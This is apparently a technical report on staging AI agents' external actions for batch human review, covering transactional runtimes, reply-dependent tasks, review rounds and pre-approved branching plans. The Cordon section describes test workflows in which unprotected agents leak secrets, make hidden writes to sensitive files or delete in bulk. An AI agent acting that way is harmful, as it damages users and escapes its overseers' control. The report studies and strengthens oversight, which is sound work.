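# Tasks that cannot be staged for review because information comes only from acting

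## What it means to stage an agent's work for review

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task by calling tools, such as running code, filling in forms or sending messages. Most agents today are built around a large language model. The model only reads and writes text, so it needs a wrapper program, called the harness, to do anything else. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2026) describe this loop in *Tracking State Footprints*. The model writes a request for a tool. The harness finds the request in the text, checks permissions, runs the tool and passes the result back. The model reads the result before it writes its next request. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) points out that the result often supplies part of that next request. For example, an agent may have to look up a customer's number before it can open the customer's file.

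Some calls change only the agent's own workspace, such as a draft in a private folder. Others have an external effect, meaning a change that reaches a person, company, market or instrument outside that workspace. The two differ most when something goes wrong. A snapshot can restore a folder, but Mraz and colleagues list a change to an external system as reversible only if the system staged it first. Otherwise, someone has to compensate by taking a second action that offsets the first, as a refund offsets a charge. Some effects can't be offset, such as the wrong person having read an email.

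Staging an action means preparing it so that someone can inspect it before it has any effect outside the system. The commit is the moment when a staged action takes effect there. With deferred commit, the agent completes a whole task using staged actions, and the system releases them only after review. This form of human oversight is limited because in some tasks the agent needs a real response to one action before it can choose the next, and a staged action gets no real response until it is released.

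Programmers already work by deferred commit. Git, the version-control system most of them use, offers staging, all-or-nothing commits and easy rollback. A coding agent edits a private copy of the code, and a colleague reads the changed lines before they join the shared version. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ranks such line-by-line previews among the most informative things an agent product can show a reviewer, and finds them much rarer than prompts to approve a single command. Other fields usually have no equivalent of Git. Mraz and colleagues give supply chains, scheduling and incident response as fields where effects are visible immediately and often irreversible.

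### Why review a finished batch

The obvious alternative to staging is to ask a person before every consequential action, but people tire of being asked. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and counts user review as a contributing factor in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

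A person watching the agent live may not be able to stop it in time when it errs. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that act faster and at greater scale than their overseers can follow, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) expresses doubt that kill switches and rollbacks will work reliably on them. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act nevertheless requires that a person be able to interrupt a high-risk system with a stop button or something similar. A stop button prevents further actions but doesn't undo earlier ones, such as forty messages sent in the minute before someone pressed it.

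*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long chain. It lists batch review among the remedies, along with approval checkpoints, live monitoring and oversight assisted by other AI systems. The main advantage of batch review is that, if nothing has taken effect yet, reviewers can read the work when it suits them instead of keeping pace with the agent. They also see the steps together, and some faults show only in combination. However, a tired reviewer can also skim a batch.

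To stage an agent's work, the software has to hold back more than changes to files. A sandbox, the sealed environment in which many agents run, doesn't do this by itself. *DeltaBox* (2026) presents a sandbox that can return to an earlier state within milliseconds, but the rollback undoes nothing on remote systems. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) calls the missing part "effect gating", in which the system would hold external actions until the work is committed and discard them if it is abandoned. Two runtimes (layers of software between an agent and its tools) published in 2026 implement effect gating.

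### Cordon: judging the task as a whole

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, start with an agent diagnosing an outage. It reads application logs that happen to contain an API key, a credential for another service. It then summarises the failures, writes a note on the repair and prepares a Slack message for the engineers on call. Each step is reasonable by itself, but together they carry material from a file containing a secret through the summary into an outgoing message, and a check on any single call would miss that.

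Cordon therefore treats the whole task as one transaction, a database term for a group of changes that succeed or fail together. It intercepts each tool call just before the harness would run it, then works in three phases.

1. *Prepare.* File changes and deletions go into a shadow copy of the workspace. When the agent reads a file again, it gets the shadow version, so it can build on its own edits while the real files stay as they were. Outgoing actions go into an outbox. Each entry records the destination, the content, the earlier results from which the content derives, the authority for sending it, and a key that prevents a second dispatch after a crash.
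2. *Validate.* Cordon checks the shadow copy, the outbox and the chain of derivations together against the user's intent, the authority the agent holds and the system's policy. One rule forbids any path from a secret to an unauthorised destination. Another stops untrusted input from justifying a change to sensitive files.
3. *Commit or abort.* If the task passes, Cordon moves the shadow changes into the real workspace and releases the approved entries in the outbox. If it fails, Cordon discards both and keeps an audit record. Where policy calls for a person's approval, the outbox holds that one action until the person decides.

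The test used 45 workflows, each with a built-in risk such as leaked secrets, hidden writes to sensitive files or mass deletions. With no protection, the agent committed the harmful effect in all 45. Stand-ins for existing defences, such as prompt guards, sandboxes and output filters, stopped 14 before commit, missed 26 and detected 5 only afterwards. Cordon stopped all 45 before commit. It also did not lower the agent's completion rate on harmless tasks, which was 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it on one standard benchmark, and 100% in both cases on another.

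Chen and colleagues built the 45 cases around faults that spread across several steps, which are the faults Cordon checks for. The result is therefore good evidence that the mechanism works on those faults, but weaker evidence about human review. Validation is automatic, and a person is involved only where approval is required. When the testers approved everything, the average workflow took 31.35 seconds, compared with 25.55 seconds without Cordon. Subtracting the computing time leaves roughly twelve seconds for the approval, which is far too little to read a batch carefully.

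### Atomix: holding only what cannot be undone

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) instead addresses the problems of tools that fail halfway and several agents working on the same records. Its runtime holds back less of an agent's work. For each tool, a developer writes a short adapter that assigns every action to a class.

- Reversible effects, such as a database entry or a refundable purchase, happen at once. Atomix keeps a compensating action ready in case the task fails.
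- Bufferable effects, such as writes to local files, wait and take effect at commit.
- Irreversible effects, such as emails, money transfers and physical actions, stop at the adapter. The tool does not run until commit.

The actions that must settle together form a transaction. When the agent has finished adding to it, the orchestrator (the program that coordinates the agents) seals it, and Atomix then rejects any further reads or effects. The sealed transaction waits until earlier work on the same resources has ended, goes through an optional check called the pre-commit hook, and then commits or aborts. Human review would take place at this hook, since Atomix does not itself judge whether an action is sensible. In a small control test, Atomix committed all 22 transactions that were wrong in content, and none after the testers installed a checking rule at the hook.

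The main test of the holding mechanism used a real sink for emails and web notifications. The testers made transactions fail in five ways, including tool errors, timeouts and outdated data, and ran 100 trials of each. The mechanism held back all 500 emails that should not have gone out and, in a parallel test, delivered all 500 valid ones. A system with no transactions sent all 500 of the emails that should have been held back. One that relied on compensation sent 400 of them, because no later step can unsend a message.

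Two older mechanisms matched Atomix's clean score, leaking nothing once the testers had wired them for the email tool. Mohammadi and colleagues claim that Atomix's advantage over them is needing less code for each tool. The clean score also depends on the developer's labels. When the testers deliberately misclassified the email, 300 of the 500 invalid messages leaked.

### The travel booking, and an email that needs an answer

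Mohammadi and colleagues illustrate their design, Atomix, with an agent that reserves a hotel, a flight and a rental car for a holiday, then emails a confirmation. The reservations count as reversible, so Atomix lets them run immediately and the providers return real confirmations. The email is irreversible, so Atomix holds it and gives the agent a synthetic acknowledgement saying the email is queued. If everything succeeds, Atomix commits, the reservations stand and the email goes out. If the flight booking fails, Atomix discards the email and cancels the existing reservations in reverse order of dependency, though the hotel may keep a cancellation fee.

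The agent gets an acknowledgement partly because its interface requires one. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) explains that a widely used chat interface requires a response to every tool call before the conversation continues. For a slow job, the harness therefore sends an interim message while the job runs and supplies the result later. In Atomix, however, the email tool has not run, so the acknowledgement contains no information about the recipient.

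This does no harm for a confirmation, because nothing later in the task depends on it. For the reservations, however, the agent has the hotel's real answer only because Atomix did not hold the request. The hotel had the booking in its system before any review could take place, so the reservations were never staged in the sense used here.

If the hotel instead has only twin rooms left, the agent might email the traveller to ask whether one is acceptable. The traveller is then a counterparty, the person, firm or other agent that receives an action and answers it. Keeping or cancelling the room is a reply-dependent step, which the agent cannot choose until a real response arrives. The message "queued" does not contain the traveller's answer. If the agent waits for that answer inside the same transaction, it will wait forever. The textbook *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) describes this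 deadlock for any buffered request whose response the transaction needs. Unless it guesses the answer, the agent has to let the orchestrator seal and commit the transaction at the email, and begin another when the traveller replies.

Atomix permits this. Its transactions normally cover one phase of an agent's activity rather than a whole long workflow. But a reviewer at the pre-commit hook then sees only the work done up to the question. Somebody has to review again before the agent sends the next message, so several smaller approvals replace a single review of the batch.

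Cordon treats the whole delegated task as one unit, and its rules keep every external effect staged until the task passes validation. Chen and colleagues give no rule for an effect whose result the agent needs before the task ends, though a few of their provisions come close. A new task or a change in the agent's authority opens a new transaction, but a pending reply does not. Read-only calls run directly, which lets the agent look up a room rate but not ask a traveller a question. A tool that declares a need for the network gets a monitored connection to allowed hosts. A command could get a live answer that way, but its request would go out before anyone reviewed the task. Cordon either blocks tools whose effects it cannot observe or records them as having crossed its boundary. The paper's discussion of limits also says that its guarantees may not cover services that change while the agent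 is using them.

A more general definition has the same gap. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) requires that a transaction's effects become visible only after validation succeeds, and it defines each step as a context, an action and the feedback that the environment returns. Both conditions can hold for a file edit in a private workspace, but they conflict for a question to a stranger, who has to see the question before answering it.

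*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) does propose a rule for held actions. The system should suspend only the steps that depend on the held action's output, carry on with the rest, and check the suspended steps against current data once the hold ends. That suits a task with one open question and plenty of other work to do. It offers much less where nearly every step waits on the one before, as can happen in five kinds of task:

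- In negotiation, the next offer depends on how the other side answers the last one.
- In customer support, the right remedy depends on what the customer says when asked.
- In trading, the next order depends on whether the previous one found a buyer or seller, and at what price.
- In live web transactions, a site may show the final price or the next form only after the agent has submitted the previous page.
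- In laboratory work, the outcome of one experiment determines which experiment is worth running next.

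## Why a withheld action cannot bring back a reply

The difficulty in all five kinds of task follows from three premises.

1. Some later step in the task depends on the reply to an earlier action.
2. That reply exists only if the earlier action reaches the counterparty.
3. Staging keeps the action from the counterparty until a reviewer has approved the whole batch.

The agent cannot write the whole batch before approval, because it can choose the later step only after it receives the reply to the earlier action. The reply comes only after the agent takes that action, which it can do only after the reviewer approves the batch.

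Since the conclusion follows from the premises, any way around it has to make one of them false.

- *Foresee the replies.* If the agent can list the likely replies and write down what it will do after each, no later step has to wait. The reviewer then approves a plan with branches.
- *Simulate the replies.* Another model can play the customer or the supplier. The agent gets an answer without contacting anyone, but the batch is only as good as the imitation.
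- *Release some actions early.* A person can review the work in several rounds, or hold back only the binding step (the action that creates an obligation or a lasting change), or approve a limit such as a spending cap and let the agent act freely within it.

A more capable agent will foresee and simulate replies better. It still can't receive an answer to a message that nobody has sent.

### The same problem in older software

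Jim Gray's *The Transaction Concept* (1981) sorts the actions in a database transaction into three types. An unprotected action, such as writing to a scratch file, needs no undoing if the transaction fails. A protected action, such as changing a database record, can and must be undone if the transaction fails. A real action, such as a cash dispenser paying out, cannot be undone. Gray's rule was that the system should only log real actions at first, and carry them out once the transaction commits. Cordon's outbox does the same for an agent's messages.

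Gray then described a case that his model could not handle. A travel agent takes a customer's dates, negotiates with airlines, car-hire firms and hotels, collects the tickets and bills the customer's card. The transaction concept "crumbles under this example", he wrote. Each booking is a complete transaction to the airline or hotel, and the travel agent can reverse it only with another transaction, such as a cancellation. Gray proposed nesting these smaller transactions inside the large one and letting outsiders see their effects before the large one commits. Each smaller transaction would leave a record of how to reverse it. If all else failed, the reversal might be a message asking a person for help.

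Gray was worried about undoing bookings and did not discuss replies, but his remedy was to release some actions early. He accepted that the actions as a whole would then no longer be all-or-nothing. He also took the idea of a transaction from contract law, where the parties negotiate for a while before the transaction and then bind themselves with a signature.

Work on transactional memory, a programming technique that runs a block of code as all-or-nothing, makes the dependence on replies explicit. If two blocks collide, the system can abandon one and run it again. Paul McKenney's textbook *Is Parallel Programming Hard* discusses what happens when such a block calls a program on another machine and needs the answer. His note *Remote Procedure Call (RPC) Within Transactions* gives the same example in five instructions: the block begins, sends a request, reads the reply as a number *i*, adds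 one to entry *i* of a table, and ends. The system can't tell whether the block may commit until it knows which memory the block touches, and that depends on *i*, which comes from the reply. But the system holds the request until it knows that the block will commit, so the block waits forever.

McKenney lists five ways out.

- Ban remote calls inside transactions.
- Let one special transaction at a time run with a guarantee that it will never abort.
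- Find cases where success is certain before the reply arrives, and give the guarantee just before sending the request.
- Find cases where the reply can move outside the transaction, and buffer the request as usual.
- Bring the remote machine into the transaction, so that both sides commit or abort together, as distributed databases do.

An agent can make a provisional request only if the other party agrees to treat it as provisional. A hotel that offers free cancellation comes close to this, but most people who receive an email from a stranger have made no such agreement.

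*Implementing and Exploiting Inevitability in Software Transactional Memory* (Spear, Silverman and colleagues, 2008) examines the guarantee that a transaction will never abort. They accept that a system can handle some irreversible operations by buffering the output, but other operations appear to need the guarantee, such as printing a prompt and then reading what the user types. The guarantee is workable for programmers because the usual threat to a transaction is a conflict with another block of code, and the system can make that block wait. It would defeat the purpose of human review, because rejecting a batch means aborting it.

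Two years earlier, the same limit had come up on a mailing list for the programming language Haskell. Benjamin Franksen suggested that a transaction could put its messages into a channel and another process could print them after commit, but he couldn't see how to extend the idea to input. Tim Harris (2006), of Microsoft Research, replied in the thread *SimonPJ and Tim Harris explain STM* that he had experimented with something similar in Java. His libraries held output until commit and put back any input the transaction had consumed if it failed. That works for input that is already waiting. But output followed by input in response to it "does not make sense in an atomic block", Harris wrote, because the user has to see the intermediate state to respond.

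*AtomicFaaS* (Heisterberg, Schirmer and Koch, 2026) describes a platform that cleans up after short cloud programs that fail halfway. Following Gray, the platform holds back an irreversible call until the program has succeeded, but only if the program doesn't need the answer. In the meantime, the program gets a placeholder, which it must not rely on. If the program does need the answer, the call goes out at once and falls outside the platform's guarantee. If the program then fails, the platform reports the call for someone to sort out by hand.

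Heisterberg and colleagues tested the platform on a trip booking that ended with a payment and a confirmation email. They made each service refuse a call or crashed the program during one, and no effects remained after any of the failures. However, the only irreversible step was the email, and nothing in the booking depended on an answer to it. The test therefore supports holding back actions that need no reply, but it didn't include holding back any that need one.

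### When a step really depends on a reply

An agent takes its steps one after another, but many of them could go into the same batch. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) gives the example of an agent that issues a refund and then notifies the customer. The notification has to quote an identifier, R42, that the refund tool returns. Before issuing the refund, the agent can't know the identifier, but it can decide to send the notification.

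In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) let a model write a call together with a later call that needs its result. The later call contains a reference to a field in that result, and the software fills in the value when it arrives. A reviewer could approve a refund and its notification in one batch, with a blank where the identifier will go. A missing value therefore makes a step reply-dependent only if the reviewer would want to see the value before approving, such as the amount in an instruction to pay whatever the supplier quotes.

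A reply matters only if it could change the agent's choice. In robotics, *Every Action-Based Sensor* (McFassel and Shell, 2020) extends Erdmann's precise theory of what information a robot needs from its sensors. According to Erdmann, the robot needs exactly the information that determines what to do now. For each action, the theory identifies the situations in which that action makes progress towards the goal. The robot has to tell two situations apart only if no single action would make progress in both.

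The same test works for replies. The agent's next step depends on the reply if at least two of the counterparty's possible answers would lead to different steps. An automatic acknowledgement of an order usually doesn't change the next step, but a message that the item is out of stock does.

McFassel and Shell also show that a task can have several equally minimal sensors, because different routes to the goal require the robot to tell different things apart. By analogy, the need for replies depends more on the plan than on the task. For example, a buyer who haggles needs an answer after every offer, while one who asks for a final price at the start needs only one answer but may pay more.

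### Irreversible actions that can wait, and reversible ones that can't

Systems for agents usually sort actions by whether they can be undone. Mohammadi and colleagues also ask whether the system can delay the action. Kovalenko and Redchych label each tool as pure, read, write or destructive, and class sending an email as destructive because the recipients have read it. Neither scheme sorts actions by whether the agent needs an answer. That is a separate question from whether the action can be undone, and all four combinations occur.

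| | The next step doesn't need the reply | The next step needs the reply |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone can undo the action** | Editing a file. The system can stage the edit and discard it if the reviewer objects. | Placing a refundable hold on a hotel room to find out whether one is free. The hold has to go out before review, but the agent can cancel it. |
| **Nobody can undo the action** | Sending a finished newsletter. The system can hold it until a reviewer approves. | Making an opening offer. Holding it brings no answer, and withdrawing it doesn't erase what the other side has learned. |

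The newsletter suits deferred commit well, even though nobody can unsend it. No other step in the task depends on a response from its readers, so review only causes some delay. The hotel hold is much easier to undo, but staging it defeats its purpose because the hotel can't reply to a request it hasn't received.

The opening offer combines both problems. Atomix, the runtime of Mohammadi and colleagues, would hold the offer like any other email, so the agent would have no reply on which to base its next one. In AtomicFaaS, the offer would go out immediately, without the platform's protection. Neither system lets the agent get a reply to the offer and still cancel it as if it had never been sent.

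### Delay, uncertainty and reading

Reply dependence is also different from slowness. A service that answers in five milliseconds causes the same deadlock as a supplier who takes a week, because neither has received the request. An overnight calculation in the agent's own workspace is slow, but it can finish before review. Speed matters once the system starts releasing actions, because an offer may expire while the next batch waits for a reviewer.

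Uncertainty alone does not prevent review. *A Probabilistic Model of Action for Least-Commitment Planning with Information Gathering* (Draper, Hanks and Weld, 1994) describes a robot that has to paint a part, then ship it if it is sound or reject it if it is flawed. There is initially a 30% chance that the part is flawed. Painting and shipping without inspection succeeds at most 70% of the time. Inspecting the part before painting raises the success rate to 97%, because the plan then fails only when the part is flawed and the sensor misses the flaw (0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03).

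The robot could inspect the part first and then submit the rest of the plan for approval. The inspection resolves much of the uncertainty, and staging would not prevent it, because inspecting the part changes nothing and involves no other party. Conversely, the sender of a newsletter may not know how readers will respond and still have nothing left to decide.

Draper and colleagues treat the information an action provides and the changes it makes to the world as separate properties. Painting a part only changes it, and inspecting it only provides information. Photographing it with a flash does both, since the photograph reveals any blemish but the flash also lights up the room and drains the battery. Staging is a problem only for actions that do both, and only when the change reaches someone outside. A system can let the agent read a published price list without review because the list already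 exists, but the answer to an offer does not exist until the agent makes the offer.

People also act to find things out. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, studied players of Tetris, a video game in which the player fits falling shapes together. Players sometimes moved a shape to the left and then back, which didn't change the board, but they could learn something worth the lost time. Kirsh and Maglio call such moves epistemic actions, as opposed to pragmatic actions, which bring the player physically closer to the goal. They argue that a description of the situation should therefore include what the player knows as well as the position of the pieces.

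When there is a counterparty, the description also has to include what they know. A Tetris player can move a shape back without giving anything away, but a buyer who withdraws an offer of £900 has still told the seller that £900 was acceptable.

Loader (2012), in *The epistemic/pragmatic dichotomy*, objects that epistemic and pragmatic actions overlap so much that they may not be two distinct types. The opening offer supports his objection, since it tests the seller's price and may also close the deal. It is therefore safer to define reply dependence by what the next step needs than by the agent's purpose in acting.

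### Three borderline cases

Kovalenko and Redchych label a product search as a read, which changes nothing, but Chen and colleagues include network requests among the actions that can make information visible outside the system. The right description depends on the query. A shop learns almost nothing from a search for printer paper, but if someone searches an outside database for the name of an unannounced product, its operator may learn something the company wanted to keep secret. That second search has an external effect, and if the results decide what the agent does next, that next step is reply-dependent. The system can't tell the two searches apart by a label on the search tool, so it would have to check the words in the query.

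Some sites check a form only when it is submitted, returning an error if any field is wrong and filing the application otherwise. The agent therefore has no safe way to test the form. Deferred commit still works if the form is correct, because the application is filed once the reviewer approves it. If the form has a mistake, the agent needs the error message to correct it, and the corrected form needs a second review. A separate button that checks the form without filing it removes the problem.

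Some companies show a price only after registration, so the agent has to give a name and an email address to see it. Registering has a small external effect, and the decision to buy depends on the price. Registration therefore resembles the refundable hotel hold. The user may be able to close the account later, but the company may keep the address. A reviewer might approve the registration quickly, but the purchase still can't be in the same batch unless the agent plans for the price in advance.

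### How many rounds of review a task needs

If no one foresees or simulates the replies, the agent can still work in review rounds. In each round a reviewer approves a batch, the system releases it, and the replies arrive before the agent writes the next batch. The least number of rounds is one more than the number of steps in the longest chain of reply-dependent steps:

*rounds = longest chain + 1*

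This measure is original to this report. The calculation numbers each step by the earliest round it can join. A step that needs no reply can join round 1. A step that needs the reply to an action in round 1 can join round 2 at the earliest, and so on. A step that builds on another step's decision can't join an earlier round than that step. The highest number is the minimum number of rounds the plan needs.

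Suppose that an agent is arranging a training day for a company's staff.

| Action | Reply it needs | Earliest round |
|---|---|---|
| Ask three venues for prices and free dates | None | 1 |
| Ask a caterer for menus | None | 1 |
| Offer the most suitable venue a lower price | The three venues' answers | 2 |
| Accept the price that the venue comes back with | The venue's answer to the offer | 3 |
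| Order lunch for delivery to the venue | The caterer's menus and the venue's answer to the offer | 3 |
| Send the staff an invitation with the address | The venue's answer to the offer | 3 |

There are eight external actions, counting each enquiry separately. Four steps must wait for replies, but at most two of them depend on each other in sequence, namely making the offer and then acting on the venue's answer. The reviewer can therefore read three batches instead of answering eight separate requests, and can check the lunch order against the booking because both are in the last batch.

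Another exchange of offers would add a round, while asking ten venues instead of three would only make the first batch longer. If the agent asked every venue for its final price in the first email, two rounds would be enough, but the company would lose the chance to bargain. If each set of replies takes a day and each review takes half a day, the three-round version takes three and a half days, compared with two days without review.

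The count is a minimum because a reviewer may reject a batch and ask for changes. Often nobody can calculate it in advance, since the agent doesn't know how many offers the venue will turn down. A log could help with the count after the task has finished. The runtime of Chen and colleagues already records which earlier results influenced each later action. But it includes cases where the later action merely copies a value, such as the refund identifier, so counting every link would give too many rounds.

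Working in rounds also changes what the reviewer can reject. Older transaction systems handled conversations with a user similarly, starting a new transaction each time the user answered. Once the first transaction had committed, the user could no longer simply cancel the whole request. Likewise, a reviewer who rejects the last batch for the training day can stop the booking, but the venue has already seen the lower offer.

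Batch review saves nothing when every action depends on the reply to the previous one, because the reviewer must then approve each action separately. For example, a ten-message negotiation in which each message responds to the last answer needs ten rounds of review, one per message.

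## Approving a plan with branches before the first step

In the ten-message negotiation, the agent could avoid a separate review of every message by writing down at the start what it will send after each answer it might get. A reviewer who approves this plan has approved every message the agent may send, so the agent can then negotiate live. Each reply determines which message the agent sends next, and nobody has to make a new decision when it arrives.

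A branching plan sets out, before execution, what to do for each foreseen response, whereas a linear plan is a fixed list of steps. Poole (1996), in *A Framework for Decision-Theoretic Planning I*, builds branching plans from four pieces: doing nothing, taking a single action, following one plan with another, and choosing by a rule of the form "if C then P, else Q". C is anything the agent will be able to observe when it reaches that point. P and Q are themselves plans, so they can contain further choices.

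The painting robot of Draper and colleagues had a linear plan, which was to paint and ship every part, and a branching plan, which was to inspect first. The branches account for the rise in success from 70% to 97%. Each step in the branching plan is labeled with the reports the robot must have received before taking it. "Ship" is labeled "ok" and "reject" is labeled "bad", so the robot skips the step whose label doesn't match the report.

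A reviewer can check all of this before the robot moves. For example, the reviewer can confirm that inspection comes before painting, because paint hides the blemish that the sensor detects, and inspecting a painted part would reveal nothing about the flaw. The reviewer can also calculate that 73% of parts will get an "ok" and that about 4% of those will be flawed (0.03 ÷ 0.73). If that is too many, the reviewer can ask for a second inspection.

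### When nobody can finish the plan in advance

The robot's plan has one branch and a definite end. De Giacomo and Levesque examine larger programs in *An Incremental Interpreter for High-Level Programs with Sensing*. They distinguish offline execution, in which the interpreter finds a complete route to success before acting, from online execution, in which it takes each action as soon as it has chosen it. Approving a complete branching plan is a form of offline execution.

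In one of their examples, a program chooses between two actions, takes a sensor reading, and then continues with one of two long subprograms depending on the reading. Online, the program needs to run only one of the subprograms, but an offline planner has to work through both before it can make even the first choice. Loops are harder still. If the program repeats a step until the reading changes, as in "keep making offers until the seller accepts", the planner can't know how many repetitions to allow for, so it has to reason about any number of them.

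De Giacomo and Levesque conclude that "sensing and off-line search do not mix well". Their offline search accepts a step only if it can find a route to success whatever the later readings are. It therefore rejects any course of action that would succeed only if a reading is favourable. An agent working online can still try such a course, but it risks reaching a dead end with no way back.

In the 1998 version of the paper, De Giacomo and Levesque called online execution the only practical style for large programs that combine choices with sensing. A year later, they wrote that it was often more practical. The weaker claim better fits their solution, which lets the programmer mark the parts of a program that deserve a full search and run the rest online. They compare this to choosing a travel agent when you have to collect a car in Amsterdam in a month. You choose the agent based on what you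 know now and leave the other decisions for later.

Their concern was computing time, which has since become much cheaper. The number of branches affects a reviewer's reading time in the same way, and that time has not become cheaper.

### Counting the branches

Suppose that an agent will send a seller six messages, and that the seller can answer each one in three ways. There is one decision to make before the first message, three before the second (one for each possible answer), nine before the third, and so on:

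1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 decision points

The conversation can end in 3⁶ = 729 ways. In general, with *k* possible replies to each of *n* messages, a full plan has (*kⁿ* − 1) ÷ (*k* − 1) decision points and *kⁿ* endings.

| Possible replies to each message | Decision points, 3 messages | Decision points, 6 messages | Decision points, 10 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 63 | 1,023 |
| 3 | 13 | 364 | 29,524 |
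| 5 | 31 | 3,906 | 2,441,406 |

The six-message plan has 364 decision points, so a reviewer who spends one minute on each needs just over six hours to approve it. Approving the six messages one at a time during the negotiation would take six minutes. Approving the full plan in advance spares the reviewer from needing to be available six times, but 358 of the decisions are about situations that will never arise.

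The planner's problem grows faster than the reviewer's. If the agent has only two options at each decision point, there are 2³⁶⁴ different plans, a number with 110 digits. No planner compares them all, so the reviewer can't assume that the plan is the best one available.

### Merging branches that lead to the same place

Most real plans are much smaller than the full tree because many branches can share a continuation. If the seller starts at £100 and each reply lowers the price by £10, leaves it unchanged or raises it by £10, then after two replies there are nine possible histories but only five possible prices, from £80 to £120. If the agent's next message depends only on the current price and the number of messages left, the plan has 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 9 + 11 = 36 decision points instead of 364, and 13 endings instead of 729.

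If the number of messages left doesn't matter either, the plan only has to cover eleven prices and may fit in a sentence: accept at £80 or less, otherwise repeat the offer of £75, and stop after six messages. This is close to a spending cap, but it also fixes what the agent will do at each price.

Merging two branches loses nothing if the history behind them doesn't affect what comes later. That history can affect what comes later in two ways.

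- *The history may help to predict the next reply.* A seller who has come down from £120 to £100 may well come down again, while one who has gone up from £80 to £100 probably won't.
- *The history may change what the outcome is worth.* If the seller offered £100 on condition that the buyer collects the goods, then £100 with delivery is a different deal.

The remedy is to keep whatever part of the history matters. Adding the direction of the last price change to the rule brings the plan to 76 decision points, still far fewer than 364. Poole describes the same choice for a robot that can see whether a door is unlocked long before it gets there. The plan can store the observation as a variable and check it at the door. Without variables, the plan has to branch when the robot sees the door and keep the branches separate until the robot arrives. Boutilier and Poole (1996), in *Computing Optimal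 Policies for Partially Observable Decision Processes*, describe the problem itself in a structured form, so the planner can ignore irrelevant distinctions from the start.

A reviewer can also approve a rule that merges too many cases. The agent will then follow the plan exactly as the reviewer read it, but negotiate worse than it could have. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much money is involved and how many hours a fuller plan would take to read.

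### A plan for screens the planner has not seen

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested how well an agent can use a computer if it has to write its whole branching plan first. They designed their system, CaMeL-NOVA, for security, but they point out that a user could also inspect or approve the plan before it runs.

The planner receives the user's request but never sees the screen. It writes a program in which each part observes, verifies and then acts. When the program runs, a second model describes the current screen. A check then compares that description with a condition in the plan, such as "a cookie banner is visible", and the result determines which of the planner's already written branches to follow. The program clicks or types only after this check. The second model can fill in values, such as the position of a button, but it can't add steps.

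The average CaMeL-NOVA plan had 213 lines of code, 41 tool calls and 40 branches. Plans for AgentDojo, an easier benchmark in which tools such as "send email" return results in a known format, averaged about five calls and four branches. About half of each CaMeL-NOVA plan went unused in any one run. Many branches are short detours, such as closing a banner or retrying a failed click, after which the plan can carry on as before. If every branch led to its own continuation, the unused share would be far larger.

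Foerster and colleagues ran the system on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and GIMP. They report that it retained up to 57% of the performance of the frontier model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and improved the performance of smaller open models by up to 19%. Both figures depend on how many attempts the system gets. The usual measure, pass@*k*, counts a task as solved if at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds.

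| | Working step by step | Whole plan, first attempt | Whole plan, best of several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the tasks it had solved step by step | 109 of 109 | 31 of 109 (28%) | 62 of 109 (57%), five attempts |
| UI-TARS, a small open model, on all tasks | 24.4% | 22.0% | 29.0%, three attempts |

The 22.0% is calculated from their published counts, and all three UI-TARS figures include the same 30 tasks that OSWorld marks as solved by default. On a first attempt, the small model's gain disappears and the frontier model keeps 28% of its performance. The comparison also favors the full plans because Foerster and colleagues limited the step-by-step agents to 15 steps. Claude scored 37.7% under that limit, while its published score with 50 steps is 58.1%.

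For review, the first attempt is the fairer measure, because the higher scores assume that someone can pick the plan that works out of several. A reviewer who also hasn't seen the screen has little basis for that choice. A benchmark can try all five plans because each attempt starts afresh, but a supplier who has received a muddled order still has it when the next attempt begins.

Better planners should improve these numbers. With the same planning method, three very different screen-reading models scored within 3.3 percentage points of each other on a set of 60 tasks, so the quality of the plan mattered more than the quality of the screen reading. Weaker planners left out fallback branches. The study used planners from 2025, and Foerster and colleagues expect single-shot planning to improve with stronger reasoning.

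A stronger planner would not help with tasks whose required steps are contained in what the agent reads. Foerster and colleagues call this a fundamental limit of their design. For example, a customer might answer, "please cancel the blue one, and send the other to my sister at this address". The planner can prepare for a cancellation or a change of address, but it can't write a branch for every request a customer might make. OSWorld tests little of this, because most of its tasks involve desktop programs, which respond to a click in much the same way every time.

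### Learning how a website works before planning

A planner can foresee more if it knows the system it will act on well. In *ACTIONENGINE* (Zhong, Faisal and colleagues, 2026), an agent explores a website in advance and maps its pages and what each page allows. The map merges branches by treating pages with the same layout as a single state, such as the product pages of a shop, which may number in the millions. The planner then writes a complete program for each task in one step.

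This agent succeeded on 91.2% of 655 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark that includes a forum, a shop and a code-hosting site. Claude Code, working step by step with the same underlying model, succeeded on 82.7%. Zhong and colleagues switched off repairs during the test, so each result reflects one attempt with one program. The WebArena result is much stronger evidence for complete plans than the OSWorld result, and many of the tasks involve changing records as well as reading them.

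However, the advance knowledge came from acting. The exploring agent ran the operations it had discovered to see what they did on the live site, and then practised on one task of each type. Without the practice, its success rate was 73.1%, lower than the step-by-step agent's. A company can explore a test copy of its own website this way, but it can't practise on a supplier without the supplier noticing.

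Of the roughly 58 tasks that failed, about 22 depended on a search. The planner had to choose the search terms before it saw any results, and couldn't change them when the site used different words. The programs can call a language model while running, to interpret text that wasn't available earlier. Someone who approves such a program approves the instruction to that model without seeing its output.

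### Full plans for questions about data

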